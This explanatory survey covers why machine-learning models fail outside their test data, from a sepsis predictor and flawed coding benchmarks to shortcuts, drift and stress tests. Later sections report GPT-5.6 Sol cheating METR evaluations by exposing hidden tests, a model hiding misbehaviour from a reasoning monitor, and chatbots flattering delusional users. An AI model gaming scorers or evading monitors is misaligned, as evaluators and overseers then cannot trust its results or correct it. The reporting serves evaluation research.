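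The first point has some force against the number of false alarms, but not against the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases, and the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The figure of 183 is the study's own count of sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. No accuracy measure can determine whether this is worth the staff's time, which is a matter of judgement.

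A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that label leakage explained much of the model's apparent performance. The researchers scored the model on 77,582 hospitalisations, counting its predictions up to three different cutoff times. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis.

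| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all hospitalisations, and a patient flagged at that stage was about as likely to have it as the average patient. Some of the fall may have occurred simply because less information about a patient is available early in a stay. But signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases, so the model had many chances to pick up the doctors' suspicion. Testing on held-out patients from the same records would not have exposed this, because their records contain the same kinds of orders.

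The model may still have helped some patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical settings and published good results. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. The MetroHealth result is evidence about benefit to patients, which an AUC can't measure, but it covers only one emergency department.

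The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

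Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international one. The new version can also be adjusted to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic had reported a range of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time was a fair guide to the results.

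But the confidence interval at each site was only about 0.01 either way, while the sites differed by 0.10. A hospital that had seen only one of these results would have been much too confident in predicting its own. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. These figures also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at one site.

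### Two audits of coding benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared test set that developers use to compare models. Public benchmarks are open to large-scale leakage because companies train language models on text and code from the internet, which may include the test problems and their solutions. Automatic scoring can be another weakness.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

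A review of 138 problems that OpenAI picked from a 500-problem coding benchmark found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify. One problem, for example, could be passed only by code containing a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. Because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of it. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

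GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a parameter introduced in a particular version of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memories of the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions. This shows that they had seen some of the material in training, but not how much it raised their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

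OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the problems broken, and that engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

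A model that passes 80.3% of the problems fails 19.7%. If 27.4% are broken, it must have passed broken problems that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. This may be partly because some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers assigned this fault to 9.4% of all problems and the agents to 4.1%. Such tests allow shortcuts, while overly strict tests penalise correct work, so a benchmark score can be too high or too low.

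### When a better score does carry over

There is good evidence on the other side. In 2021 Miller and colleagues compared large numbers of models on ordinary test data and on shifted data, and found that the two accuracies often rise together along a nearly straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, repeated the comparison with at least 150 models for most shifts. The line appears after a rescaling of both accuracies:

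Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary data) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a and b depend on the shift. For CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of photographs made to reproduce an older one, a is 0.842 and b is −0.216. A model that is 90% accurate on the original photographs should then be about 81% accurate on the new ones, and a model at 95% should reach about 88%. Accuracy falls in both cases, but the better model stays better.

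R² measures how well a line fits by giving the share of the variation it accounts for. It was 0.97 or higher in six of the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues present, including new photographs, artificial fog and snow, and satellite images. Improving the ordinary test score is a sensible way for developers who face shifts like these to improve performance on the shifted data.

One proposed explanation is that a less accurate model is seldom right about a case that a more accurate one gets wrong. If it never were, all the better model's errors would also be errors of the worse model, and the better model would remain at least as accurate however the mix of those cases changed. A shortcut breaks this condition. A model that classifies birds by their background gets a water bird on land wrong, while a slightly less accurate model that uses the bird's own features gets it right.

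The linear relation was much weaker in the other two shifts. R² was 0.74 for wildlife photographs from camera traps and 0.26 for images of cancer tissue, where models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data had very different accuracies on the shifted data. Baek and colleagues also mention later studies that found curved or even negative relations. The pneumonia experiments had already produced a negative relation between AUC at the training hospitals and AUC in Indiana.

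Even if a line fits the scores of models ranging from poor to excellent almost perfectly, it can't reliably show which of two nearly equal models will do better on shifted data. Suppose accuracies on shifted data have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and R² is 0.99. The typical distance from the line is then 10 × √0.01 = 1 point. If two models' ordinary scores differ by 0.1 points, the line predicts a difference of about 0.1 points on the shifted data, but the chance variation in that difference is about 1.4 points. The model with the higher ordinary score will therefore do better on the shifted data only about 53% of the time. The results for the 50 copies of ResNet-50 are consistent with this, since their scores were much further apart on some kinds of damaged photograph than on ordinary ones.

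## How the same failures appear in language models and agents

Most of the models described so far do one job, such as predicting default or classifying photographs, while a language model does many. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, then adjust it with smaller sets of examples or rewards, a step called fine-tuning. An agent uses such a model, or another learned rule, to take a series of actions, like editing files or moving a robot arm.

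Broadly trained models can still fail in all three ways. A model can reach the right answer through the wrong cue, its training text ends at some date, and different behaviours can earn the same reward.

### Shortcuts in text

Word overlap misled the 100 copies of BERT to varying degrees. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists other cues that researchers have found language models rely on, including frequent labels and the order of a prompt.

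If most of the examples a model has seen are labelled "positive", it may favour "positive" regardless of the text. One correction is to divide the probability it gives each label by the probability it gives that label for an input without content, such as "N/A". Suppose the model gives "positive" a 70% chance for "N/A" and a 60% chance for a real film review. Dividing gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "negative". Rescaled to add up to 1, these values give "positive" a 39% chance, so the answer changes to "negative".

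Models can use an answer's position as a cue in multiple-choice tests. If the right option comes first in 40% of a benchmark's four-option questions, a model that always picks the first option scores 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options. A developer can reduce the effect of position by asking each question four times, with every option in every position once, and averaging the results.

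People and models that judge answers often prefer longer ones, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to use length as a cue and raise its score just by writing more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding language models for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on a model of human preferences.

### Averaging over edited inputs

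Matton and colleagues studied two cues. In one task, a language model grades a solution to a maths problem, and the cue is a sentence at the end stating that the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect, or is unsure. In the other, the model decides from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is the person's gender.

Their method leaves the model as it is and changes the input. An editor, which can be another language model, produces one version of the text for each value of the cue, with everything else unchanged. The trained model gives a probability for each version, and the method averages them:

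f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) M(x_s)

Here x_s is the text with the cue set to s, M(x_s) is the model's probability that the label is 1, and the weights w_s add up to 1. The original cue no longer affects the result, as long as the weights don't depend on it.

Matton and colleagues prove which weights are best. Let C be the part of the text that bears on the label, such as the job duties in a biography. The best weights are

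w_s(x) = P_train(S = s | C)

or how often each value of the cue accompanied that content in training. The proof assumes a perfect editor and a model that has learned the training probabilities exactly, so that M(x_s) = P_train(Y = 1 | C, S = s). Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives P_train(Y = 1 | C), by the law of total probability. This is the most accurate prediction whose risk stays the same when the link between cue and label changes.

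These weights depend on the training data, so Matton and colleagues conclude that in general nobody can find them from the trained model and unlabelled data alone. They state this as a consequence of the formula, without a separate proof, but a small example shows why it is true. Suppose a model gives a biography a 90% chance of describing a paralegal if the subject is a woman, and 50% if the subject is a man. Two different training sets could have produced these probabilities.

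| Women among paralegals in training | Women among attorneys in training | Best weight on the "woman" version | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.63 | 75% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.36 | 64% |

If gender is unrelated to occupation in the new data, a user can't tell from those data which training set was the real one, and therefore whether the right answer is 75% or 64%.

One way around this is to weight each version by the probability that the language model assigns to its text. This gives the best weights if the model has learned how common such texts were in training and the edits all read equally naturally. Another way is to weight all versions equally, which gives 70% in the example whichever training set was real. The resulting probabilities are somewhat wrong, but under the paper's assumptions the ranking of cases is the best possible. Changing the cue shifts the log-odds by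 the same amount for every text, so a text with stronger evidence in its content always gets a higher average. The full method runs three checks on unlabelled data and uses equal weights if any of them fails.

In the experiments, six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters learned from data with a strong cue. For example, the opinion "incorrect" accompanied 95% of the incorrect maths solutions and only 5% of the correct ones. The table gives the average AUC for models that learned to predict only the label.

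| | Maths, cue as in training | Maths, cue reversed | Occupation, cue as in training | Occupation, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.964 | 0.077 | 0.992 | 0.378 |
| Averaging over edits | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.956 | 0.945 |

The maths grader would have scored an AUC of 0.964 on an ordinary held-out test. When the opinions were reversed, it ranked nearly every wrong solution above the right ones. Models with no fine-tuning scored 0.113 on the reversed maths test, so they already tended to agree with the user.

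Averaging matched balanced training on occupations but not on maths, possibly because the opinion sentence had deprived the models of the training signal they needed to learn grading. Editing the input can't restore that signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because in models that had also learned to predict the input text, averaging did slightly better than balanced training on maths (0.725 against 0.688).

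The method also requires users to know the cue and its possible values in advance, and averaging lowers accuracy wherever the cue is still useful. Matton and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results vary with the random seed.

### Robots in cluttered scenes

Developers of robot models take a network trained on large collections of images, instructions or movements and fine-tune it on demonstrations of a task. The demonstrations show the right movements but not which parts of the image matter, so a model could learn to locate a mug by its position relative to another object on the table.

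In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four robotic foundation models on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations each. They then placed three to five irrelevant objects on the tabletop. As a remedy, they tried using a small network to mark the relevant parts of each image and penalising the robot model during training for attending to anything else. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

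| Model | Usual scene | Irrelevant objects added | Objects added, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78% | 34% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 27% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 83% | 41% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 53% | 79% |

On a real robot arm, π0.5 averaged 60% over five tasks in the usual scene and 27% in the altered one. With the remedy, it averaged 69% in the usual scene and 53% in the altered one.

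This is good evidence of fragility but weaker evidence of reliance on backgrounds, because the researchers added objects, or in one task opened a cabinet door, without swapping the table or the wall. Extra objects can also block the arm or hide the target. Obstruction can't explain all of the loss, though, because the remedy recovered much of it with the objects still in place.

Sun and colleagues also measured how much π0.5's attention overlapped with the regions that people had marked as relevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.17 in the usual simulated scenes, where the robot mostly succeeded, and 0.16 in the altered ones. This is consistent with the model relying on a shortcut that works until the scene changes. The remedy raised the overlap to over 0.9, but it trained the model specifically to increase that overlap, so the success rates are better evidence that it works.

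Visual mistakes can have causes other than shortcut learning. He and colleagues examined a system that picked up the wrong object when two looked alike, and attributed the mistake to shortcut learning. They didn't identify a cue that the system relied on, so it may have been bad at telling the objects apart.

### A fixed training cutoff

The text used to train a language model ends at a cutoff date. After that, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change while the question stays the same. This is concept drift, because the answer depends on the date and the question doesn't include it. A coding model has the same problem when a library's developers remove a function the model learned to use.

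If the system adds today's date and current search results to the prompt, the input may again determine the answer. This largely removes the drift, provided the search finds the right page and the model relies on that page over what it learned in training. A test made of questions and answers from before the training cutoff doesn't measure either condition.

### When the provider changes the model

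Many people and companies use a language model through a provider's service, and the provider can alter the model without changing its name. This differs from concept drift because the model has changed while the right answers have stayed the same. Users can tell the two apart by repeating a fixed set of questions whose right answers can't change. A worse score then suggests that the service has changed.

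*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to figures reported at the time in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. It tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "not prime". The default guess had changed, but neither version could really do the task. The coding test was similarly flawed because it counted an answer as correct only if the whole output ran as a program, so the June version lost marks for adding explanatory text around its code.

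In the current version of the study, which uses both primes and other numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If the test is evenly split, a constant guess would score 50%, so the March model did have some ability to tell primes from other numbers. The critics had excluded numbers with factors below 30, which are the easiest to rule out as primes, and this may explain part of the disagreement. The study also found that GPT-3.5 got better at the prime-number task and GPT-4 got better at questions that require several facts.

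The critics are right that the original tests showed changed behaviour more than lost ability. But when a company's software passes the model's code directly to another program, a few sentences added to that code are enough to break the product. AI as Normal Technology also makes this point.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a further change in ChatGPT-5, under the same model name. It compares results from October 2025, on a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, with those the test's creators had published in August. In the August results, harmful behaviours such as flattery outnumbered helpful ones such as pushback by about ten to one. In October, the helpful ones outnumbered the harmful ones by a similar factor. Different teams ran the two tests, which could have affected the result, but an older model, ChatGPT-4o, behaved about the same both times.

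For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a tiny request every hour to 189 hosted models from ten providers for over four months, and recorded the probabilities of the first output token (a word or part of a word). They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models (15%). Two providers they asked would not discuss the details, though one said it made changes regularly. Most services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works without them, using inputs for which even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the output. It costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. A detected change may be harmless, and neither method measures whether the answers got worse.

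A model's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay fixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes poor answers from its Claude models in 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's notice that a faulty update had degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three changes to the product around the model, each of which affected different users at different times.

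Measuring such changes takes care because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a rate of harmful answers that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, that is 4 harmful answers against 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Kaplan therefore first compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how large a difference noise alone produces.

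Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, but with reasoning on, it looked the same as a model trained only on correct advice until that share reached 90%. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore expose a change that did not show up in earlier tests.

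### One reward, several goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to take actions that earn a high reward. If two goals lead to the same rewarded actions throughout training, the reward can't determine which one the agent will pursue afterwards. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for the wrong goal.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so running to the right-hand end earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

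They counted this outcome separately from runs in which the agent died or got stuck. The distinction matters because an agent that falls into a pit achieves nothing, while a skilled agent with the wrong goal can carry out a long, effective plan that nobody wanted. Agents pursued the wrong goal less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, because running to the end of those levels no longer guaranteed the reward.

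"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. The agent might contain nothing like a plan, only a habit of moving right, in which case its failure is an ordinary shortcut with position as the cue. Whether we call it a goal or a habit, we would predict the same behaviour when the coin is moved. The distinction matters for agents that can find new routes to the same end, because they can keep going when a familiar route is blocked, while an agent acting only from habit would stop.

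Fine-tuning language models leaves similar gaps. Kaplan describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on insecure code made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational, so the code alone did not determine what the model learned. Kaplan also describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. Chat-based safety training made its chat answers look good, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

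Most comparisons of language models that differ only in their random seed use small models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Training was similar across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. This is more reassuring than the results for BERT, but it concerns ordinary performance, and the models were much smaller than those in commercial use. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, developers never repeat the main training of the largest models because it takes months and is so expensive. The variation between seeds is therefore unknown for these models.

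### Exploiting the scorer

An agent can also get a high score by attacking the way its work is marked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes half the time.

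METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

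| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

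Exploiting a scorer resembles using a shortcut because in both cases a system can score highly without the intended skill. The resemblance is closer when developers train an agent against a flawed scorer, because cheating then earns at least as much reward as honest work and training does not discourage it. This corresponds to the structural failure in the coloured digits example.

Testers need to check for shortcuts and exploits differently. A shortcut depends on a correlation in the data, so changing the data exposes it. An exploit depends on a flaw in the scorer and keeps working on any new task that the same scorer marks, so a fresh set of problems may not expose it. A model that relies on a shortcut often lacks the intended skill, as the network trained on stars and moons did, while a model that uses an exploit may be able to do the task. An agent can also discover an exploit during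 the test, even if nothing like it appeared in training.

A repaired scorer can still have flaws. Kaplan describes work by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving in its written reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on misbehaving. METR therefore says that a large drop in visible misconduct in future models could be a cause for concern, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

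### Does scale remove these failures?

There is good reason to expect larger models and more data to solve the problem for some shortcuts. A broad dataset contains more exceptions to any one cue, and a model already trained on a lot of text needs fewer exceptions to stop relying on it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models handled misleading cues better because they generalised from the few training examples in which the cue was wrong.

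That explanation applies only when the data contain some exceptions. In CoinRun, no number of extra levels with the coin at the far right would have helped. Fine-tuning can also bring the problem back, because it uses narrow data. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters and SmolVLA about 450 million, yet when Sun and colleagues added irrelevant objects, both models kept only 44% of their usual success rate. The models differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean test of scale, but using a large pretrained model did not guarantee robustness.

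Making a model larger and training it on more text can't remove concept drift, because past text doesn't contain next year's facts. A larger model may be better at using current documents, but it still needs a search to find them.

Some failures may get worse as models become more capable. Kaplan cites a study in which harmful medical advice affected a model with 32 billion parameters much more than one with 8 billion, and another in which larger models were better at recognising that they were being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also suggests this, since finding hidden tests takes skill. However, it is only one model, and METR warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also influence how often a model cheats.

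## Tests that can expose a hidden weakness before release

The bank never stated its requirement for people with short credit histories precisely enough to test a model against it. D'Amour and colleagues call a testable requirement of this kind a contract. It describes explicitly how a predictor should behave, and a stress test can show that the predictor doesn't behave that way.

A usable requirement names the cases, the measure and the tolerance, and developers should fix all three before they see any results. The bank might require that, among applicants with less than a year of credit history, the average predicted chance of default is within 3 percentage points of the share who actually default. Suppose its old records contain 400 such applicants. The model predicted 12% on average and 17% defaulted, so the gap, with its 95% confidence interval, is

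0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 400) = 0.05 ± 0.037

or from 1.3 to 8.7 points. Part of this interval lies within the tolerance and part outside, so the model has neither passed nor failed. With 1,600 applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from 3.2 to 6.8 points, and the model would fail.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical models before release, allows a verdict of "inconclusive". In its demonstration, a model had an AUC of 0.96 on 2,000 test patients. The researchers then added noise to the inputs to imitate differences between laboratories, rescaled patients' ages by 5% or 6%, and varied the decision threshold. The model failed the checks for reliability and sensitivity, and its result for inclusivity was inconclusive. The researchers had constructed the outcome themselves, so the demonstration shows that such checks can find problems in a model with a high AUC,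 but not how often real models have them.

### Performance by subgroup

The simplest stress test needs only ordinary test data and a record of who belongs to which group. Developers choose a feature A, such as length of credit history, and divide the test set D′ by its values:

D′_a = {(x_i, y_i) in D′ : A_i = a}

They then compute the same measure for each group and compare the results. Worst-group accuracy, described earlier for the bird photographs, is the lowest of these figures.

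Failing a subgroup test shows that a model makes worse predictions for one group, but not why. The model may rely on a cue that doesn't predict that group's outcomes, or those outcomes may be harder for any model to predict. If another model trained on the same data does much better on that group, the data contain information that the original model didn't use.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a model does equally well on 20 groups and the developers test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, when the tests are independent. Testing each at the 0.25% level keeps that chance below 5%, but the tests are then more likely to miss small gaps unless the groups are larger.

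Subgroup tests cover only the groups that somebody recorded. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain too few people to test. The test cases also come from the old data, so the tests will miss a model's reliance on a cue that accompanies the right answer in every group.

### Performance on shifted data

For this test, developers define a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in a chosen way, draw test cases from it and compute the usual performance measure. They can create P′ by applying a transformation T to each input and keeping its label, so that the test cases are pairs (T(x), y). The damaged photographs in ImageNet-C are an example. Developers can also collect new data with a different instrument or at a different place.

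A failure shows that performance falls under that shift, but the shift may contain several changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case in which five models for chronic kidney disease all had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out patients. On 100 patients from a different hospital database, their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing. Their predicted probabilities were off by more than 68 percentage points on average.

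But the new data lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so the models may have failed because they were missing information. Also, 23.7% of patients in the new data had the disease, compared with 62.5% in the original data, and that difference alone would worsen calibration. The paper presents the result as an illustration of what can happen, not as an estimate of performance in a hospital.

Passing a test is evidence only that a model can handle the type and severity of data shift tested. For example, copies of ResNet-50 that handled blurred images well did not always handle pixelated ones well.

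### Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect

An average over shifted data doesn't identify which change in the input altered the answer. D'Amour and colleagues describe a more targeted test, the contrastive evaluation, which applies several edits T_1 to T_m to the same input x_i and compares the model's outputs within each matched set:

z_i = (T_1(x_i), ..., T_m(x_i))

If the edits should not change the answer, testers measure the share of sets in which the model's answers differ. They don't need correct labels to do this.

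Suppose a developer cuts 500 birds out of photographs and pastes each one onto two backgrounds, its usual kind and the opposite kind. The model must label each image "land bird" or "water bird".

| | Right on opposite background | Wrong on opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| Right on usual background | 430 | 41 |
| Wrong on usual background | 9 | 20 |

The answer changes for 41 + 9 = 50 birds, or 10%, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 12.6%. Accuracy falls from 94.2% to 87.8%, a drop of 6.4 points. Let b = 41 and c = 9 be the two kinds of change, and n = 500. The standard error of the drop is

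√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.0138

so its interval runs from 3.7 to 9.1 points. If the two accuracies came from different sets of 500 birds, the margin would be 3.5 points instead of 2.7, because differences between the birds would add noise.

This failure is stronger evidence than the others because the bird is the same in both pictures. But pasting can leave visible edges, so the developer should also move each bird between two backgrounds of the same kind. If that changes 2% of answers, the kind of background probably accounts for about 8 of the 10 percentage points. Developers can count changed answers in the same way for text, for example after replacing only the name in a loan application.

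If none of the 500 answers had changed, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The result would also apply only to backgrounds like those in the test. A model that calls every picture a land bird would pass because its answer never changes, so developers need to check accuracy as well.

A test can also change an input that should move the output in a known direction. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes drawing rules for such tests from medical guidelines. For example, if a patient's organ failure score gets worse and nothing else changes, the predicted risk of death should not fall. In a pilot on heart disease data, three models with AUCs from 0.849 to 0.900 broke the five chosen rules in 27% to 87% of cases. The researchers also planted a fault by reversing the sign of a blood pressure input. The AUC did not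 reveal the fault, but the violation rate shifted by 31 to 67 percentage points.

A model can break a rule and still predict correctly. For example, if doctors treat patients with a worse reading more intensively, those patients may really do better, and a model can learn this pattern. Withholding treatment because of the prediction would still be dangerous. The paper proposes checking the rules themselves in five stages before anyone applies them to a model.

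### Searching for groups nobody has named

These tests require someone to suspect a problem first, but slice discovery algorithms look for groups that nobody has defined. They convert each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and then cluster similar images on which the model makes many errors. A person looks at a cluster and describes what its images have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

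Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are correct. Fifteen computer science students each examined 12 groups of images from an object recognition model. Some groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of errors. The students did not know which groups were which. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on images that fitted it was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

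Of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors.

Students easily found a common theme in many groups, but a clear theme did not make their description more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a theme, so a group can contain ten misclassified pictures of broccoli on pizza even if the model recognises most such pictures. Three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases. These descriptions are therefore hypotheses, and developers should test the model on fresh images that fit them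 before spending money on a remedy.

*SpurLens* (2025) automates more of the search for misleading cues in language models that also accept images. An object detector ranks pictures by how clearly a suspected cue appears, and the method compares the model's performance at the top and bottom of the ranking. For 20 object-cue pairs, the resulting performance gaps correlated at 0.988 with gaps calculated from human labels. But pictures with and without a cue can differ in other ways, so a gap found by ranking is weaker evidence that the model relies on the cue than a change in its answer after a picture is edited.

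### Looking inside the model

Developers can also check whether a model's internal features contain a suspected cue. They run images with and without the cue through the network, record the activity of one of its layers, and train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier works on new images, the network has encoded the cue. The network may still not use the cue, because networks encode many things that don't affect a particular answer.

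TCAV, a method for testing concepts, adds a check for use. If θ is the direction in the layer's activity that separates images with the cue from those without it, h is the activity for a given image, and f_k is the score for class k, then

sensitivity = ∇_h f_k(h) · θ

A positive value means that moving the internal activity towards the cue raises the score for that class.

Testers can make an attribution map without naming a cue first. The basic version is a heat map that gives every pixel the value |∂f_k(x)/∂x|, which is how much a small change in that pixel would alter the score. Because it measures the effect of tiny changes, it doesn't directly show what would happen if the whole region disappeared. Chen and colleagues describe explanations based on such gradients as only weakly faithful to the model's actual decisions.

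Maps can work well when the viewer knows where to look. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned from car pictures with a small white square in one corner and cat pictures without it. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point was on the square 96% of the time with a basic map and 100% with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's later layers. On pictures without the square, the brightest point was in the same corner 56% of the time with the basic map and 92% with Grad-CAM. A developer who didn't know about the square would have had to figure out why an empty corner mattered.

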